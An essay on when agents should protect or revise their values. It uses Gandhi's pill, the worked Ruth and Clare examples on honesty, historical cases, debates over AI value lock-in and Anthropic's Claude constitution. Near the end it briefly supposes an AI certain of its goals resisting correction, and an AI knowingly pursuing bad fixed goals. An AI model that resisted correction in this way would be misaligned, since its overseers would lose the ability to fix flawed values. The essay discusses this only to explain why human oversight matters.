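Suppose Gandhi learns that his pacifism came from a pill he swallowed as a child. If pacifism is one of his terminal values, he still doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he has no mistake to correct. If it is his best estimate of what is right, he should become less confident in it and look for reasons that don't depend on the pill.

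In another version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his ends in ways he can't foresee. If his ends are settled, he has to weigh the good he could do with a better mind against the risk that he will stop wanting to do it. If he holds his pacifism provisionally, he may welcome a change of view as a probable correction. But he would need some reason to think that greater intelligence leads people to better values, not just different ones.

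Ruth does seem to have a fixed end, since she wants to care about whatever matters. A pill that destroyed her interest in whether she was mistaken would prevent every later correction, so she has the same reason to refuse it as Gandhi has to refuse his. The argument therefore gives her a reason to protect the concern that keeps her checking her views, but not her present view of honesty.

### What a change would cost Clare and Ruth

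In the choice Ruth and Clare faced earlier, the lie scored 6.0 and the truth 6.8 for both of them. Clare values a fixed blend of welfare and honesty. If someone converted her to the view that only welfare matters, she would lie, which is 0.8 worse than telling the truth by her present values.

Ruth could gain up to 2.4 from a change that left her certain of whichever view was right. But suppose a colleague could persuade her that only welfare matters, even if that was false. She would then lie whichever view was right, so her expected score would be 6.0, and she would lose the same 0.8 as Clare.

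| Change | Worth to Clare | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes certain of whichever view is right | −0.48 | +2.4 |
| She becomes certain that only welfare matters, whether or not it is true | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Clare's figure in the first row is based on a 60% chance that the change would leave her valuing only welfare, the same as Ruth's credence that only welfare matters. Both have something to protect, but only Ruth also has something to gain, so the same year of study could be well worth it for her and a small loss for Clare.

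Most influences are somewhere between the two rows. If Ruth thinks there is a probability q that a change would track the truth perfectly, and that otherwise it would just convert her to the welfare view, she should expect to gain 2.4q − 0.8(1 − q). This is positive if q is above a quarter, so she can be fairly open-minded, at least about this choice.

An influence can carry some real evidence and still harm her. Suppose her colleague has a 90% chance of convincing her that only welfare matters if that view is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. If she acts on whatever she ends up believing, her expected score is 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8), or 6.72, slightly worse than if they had never spoken. Because he would probably convince her even if the view were false, being convinced should have raised her credence in it only from 0.6 to about 0.66, just under the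 two-thirds at which she ought to start lying.

In the usual formal models, as Bostrom points out, information never has negative value. But Ruth ends up worse off here because she gives her colleague's arguments more weight than they deserve. Before accepting an influence, she should ask whether it would have changed her mind just as easily if she had been right all along. The sales job would have, so she has as much reason as Clare to count its effect on her against it. A year of philosophy is more promising if she reads both sides, though she might still be swayed by whoever writes best.

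### Changes too small to refuse

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes how someone's values can erode through a series of small changes, which is a more realistic danger than a single pill that turns him into a murderer. In its example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He takes it, since he will still be very peaceful and can give the money to charity. He might sensibly decide to take five such pills and stop. But by the time he considers a sixth, he is 5% less of a pacifist and doesn't mind losing another 5%. If he keeps reasoning this way, he ends up as a murderer.

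Clare could lose her honesty in small steps. At present she puts 40% of the weight on the scale on which honesty matters. Suppose she lowers this by one percentage point at a time, in return for small favours. The first six steps don't change what she tells her friend, because at 34% the truth still scores higher than the lie, by 6.68 to 6.60. At 33% the lie scores 6.70 and the truth 6.66, so she lies. By her original values, lying is 0.8 worse than telling the truth. But when she decides whether to take the seventh step, the weight is already down to 34%, and by the values she has then, lying is only 0.08 worse.

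The essay recommends choosing a line in advance and making it hard to cross. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who must destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. The essay also describes someone who starts a computer game in the evening and means to stop at midnight. At midnight ten more minutes seem harmless, and another ten seem just as harmless at ten past, so he is still playing at sunrise. He does better if he treats midnight as the only line he will ever respect.

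A line like this suits Clare, who could refuse to let the weight fall below 35%. It suits Ruth less well, because a fixed limit on her credence would block good arguments as well as bad ones. She can instead limit how she changes her mind. For example, she might decide never to revise her view of lying while a friend is crying in front of her, or before she has talked to somebody who disagrees with the new view.

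### Two mistakes about one's own values

Someone who mistakes a provisional moral belief for a terminal value may reject evidence that would have corrected the belief. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may let people argue or pressure her out of a value she would have kept if she had understood herself better.

The defense of American slavery shows how people can take a view they once doubted and make it steadily harder to question. In the late eighteenth century, many Southern leaders called slavery an evil and hoped it would eventually end, though they went on owning slaves. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. In 1861 the Confederate states adopted a constitution that forbade their congress to pass any law impairing the right to own slaves. Slaveholders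 had a great deal of money at stake, so this was hardly an innocent confusion about their own values.

Lev Kopelev made something like the opposite mistake. As a young communist in 1932 and 1933, he helped seize grain from starving Ukrainian peasants, as he recounts in his memoir *The Education of a True Believer*. He found the children's screams almost unbearable, but he told himself that he must not give in to pity because the seizures were historically necessary. He treated his compassion as a weakness that a good enough theory could overrule. Part of his error was factual, since he also believed the peasants were hiding grain. But he also seems to have been arguing himself out of something he cared about more deeply than the theory.

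For an individual, losing a terminal value is usually harder to undo than closing a question too early. If Ruth wrongly decides that honesty is beyond argument, her friends can still press the arguments on her. But if Clare loses her concern for honesty, her new values give her no reason to recover it. She would score the lie at 10 and think her old scruples had denied other people comfort for no good reason. Kopelev's compassion did return. In 1945 he tried to protect German civilians from Soviet soldiers and was imprisoned for it. But perhaps he had only suppressed his compassion in Ukraine, not lost it.

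A group with power over others can make a closed question much harder to reopen. The US House dropped its gag rule on antislavery petitions after eight years because some of its own members kept attacking it, but it took a war to end slavery. When the oppressors or their children later changed their minds, it was too late to help the people who had died in the meantime.

If Ruth can't tell which kind of commitment she has to honesty, it is usually safer to keep acting on it for now and go on listening to the arguments against it. She can still give up honesty next year if those arguments look good, but once she has given it up, it may be much harder to get back.

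### Whether to lock values in

Value lock-in means fixing a set of values so that later reflection cannot change them. Some people think an AI far more capable than any human could do this for a whole civilisation, and they disagree about whether it should.

In one online debate, a defender of lock-in argued that people confuse two kinds of value change. On this view, instrumental values change when we learn more about the world, which is good. Terminal values change for complicated and sometimes random reasons, which is almost always bad, because no fact can show that an end is mistaken. For example, someone may want all human beings to flourish but think that people of another race are subhuman. If he meets some of them, realises he was wrong and starts to care about them, only his instrumental values have changed. The defender concluded that a superintelligent AI with our values should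 lock in our terminal values at once and let the instrumental ones change.

An opponent replied that nobody can sort human values cleanly enough to do this. Hunger drives us to eat as if eating were an end in itself, yet people pay hundreds of dollars a month for drugs that reduce their hunger, because they want to be healthier or slimmer. Many Christians want to become better Christians for its own sake, so one of their ends is to change their ends. Much of what we value also reflects our time and place, so anyone who locked in today's values would probably lock in many that seem to be ends only because we are used to them.

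The simplest test for a terminal value is also one of the least reliable. You ask yourself why you want something, and if you just want it, it is terminal. The defender relied on this test to claim that provisional moral beliefs and terminal values are easy to tell apart in principle, so the opponent has the stronger argument here.

The case for lock-in would be weak even if we could perfectly distinguish our terminal values from our provisional beliefs, since people can have good reason to revise a terminal value when no fact has changed. Fixing Ruth's present weights would put her in the same position as Clare. It would protect her from losing 0.8 through a colleague's persuasion, but she would give up the chance of gaining 2.4.

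The defender also answered moral realists by arguing that if learning about the world could reveal what is good, a superintelligent AI would find out and act accordingly, so there would be nothing to argue about. This assumes that such knowledge would motivate an AI whatever its final goals were. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that this could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate every fully rational agent. If he is right, an AI with fixed final goals might understand that they were bad and still pursue them.

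The opponent of lock-in also feared drift. Suppose people use new technology to change what they want, and a loyal AI adopts their new values and helps them make the next change. Everyone would approve of each step, but after a thousand steps their descendants might value nothing we would recognise. This is Gandhi's problem with the small pills, except that nobody outside the process can hold people to a promise.

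Dale and Saad find both mistakes in the training of AI systems. They discuss arguments that, like Sharon Street's, use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Engineers could train a system to ignore all such arguments, but some of the arguments may be sound. Dale and Saad also doubt that this training would work on a very capable system, which might notice that someone had kept the arguments from it and infer that hearing them would have given it good reason to change.

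A system that yielded to every such argument would soon lose values it ought to keep. It might correctly learn to reject a bias against other species because the bias grew out of tribalism, and then, for the same reason, stop treating friends and family as important. Dale and Saad think a system should respond to some of these arguments and resist others, and they explain why training one to do so reliably would be hard.

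### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has had to decide in practice which values an AI system should treat as fixed. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution" that it uses to train its model Claude. *Claude's constitution* expresses the hope that it will help AI models embody the best in humanity. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who came to doubt the authority of idealised values, wrote parts of many sections. Several Claude models also contributed.

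Anthropic treats a few prohibitions as absolute. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions one of them, the ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Outside these prohibitions, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. This gives Claude room to work out what a value requires, much as Ruth did with honesty, but it doesn't mean Claude may give the value up.

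Anthropic also ranks safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, above ethics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, the company does this during the current phase of AI development because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct, not because it thinks safety ultimately matters more. Claude is supposed to keep to this priority for now, and the reason is instrumental, as it is for the Ruth who never reconsiders her rule about lying because she is a poor judge of which lies are harmless.

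The argument about Gandhi's pill explains why Anthropic would want such a rule. A system that was certain its goals were right would have a reason to resist correction, whereas one that was unsure might treat people's objections as evidence. But a system can be confident and wrong, so its developers can't rely on its doubts. Still, a model that always obeyed its developers would only be as good as they were, so Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic asks.

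The absolute prohibitions might entrench a mistake, as any settled commitment might. For biological weapons, that risk seems worth taking. Anyone who offers Claude an ingenious argument for helping to make one is much more likely to be manipulating it than to have discovered something about ethics, and the harm from giving in could be enormous.

The constitution is open to revision. Anthropic published an earlier version in 2023, and Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* reports that the company expects to adapt the new one as AI develops. So a value that Claude must treat as settled may be provisional for Anthropic. Treating it as settled protects the value from people who try to talk Claude out of it, but a great deal then depends on Anthropic's judgment.

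That judgment has attracted political attention. In October 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), a piece on the ethicists behind the constitution. Anti-realists can hold values provisionally too, but doubting that morality is objective makes it harder to say what Anthropic means when it worries that Claude's values may be flawed. If there are no moral facts, flawed values must be ones that fall short of what somebody would want on reflection, and someone has to decide whose reflection counts.
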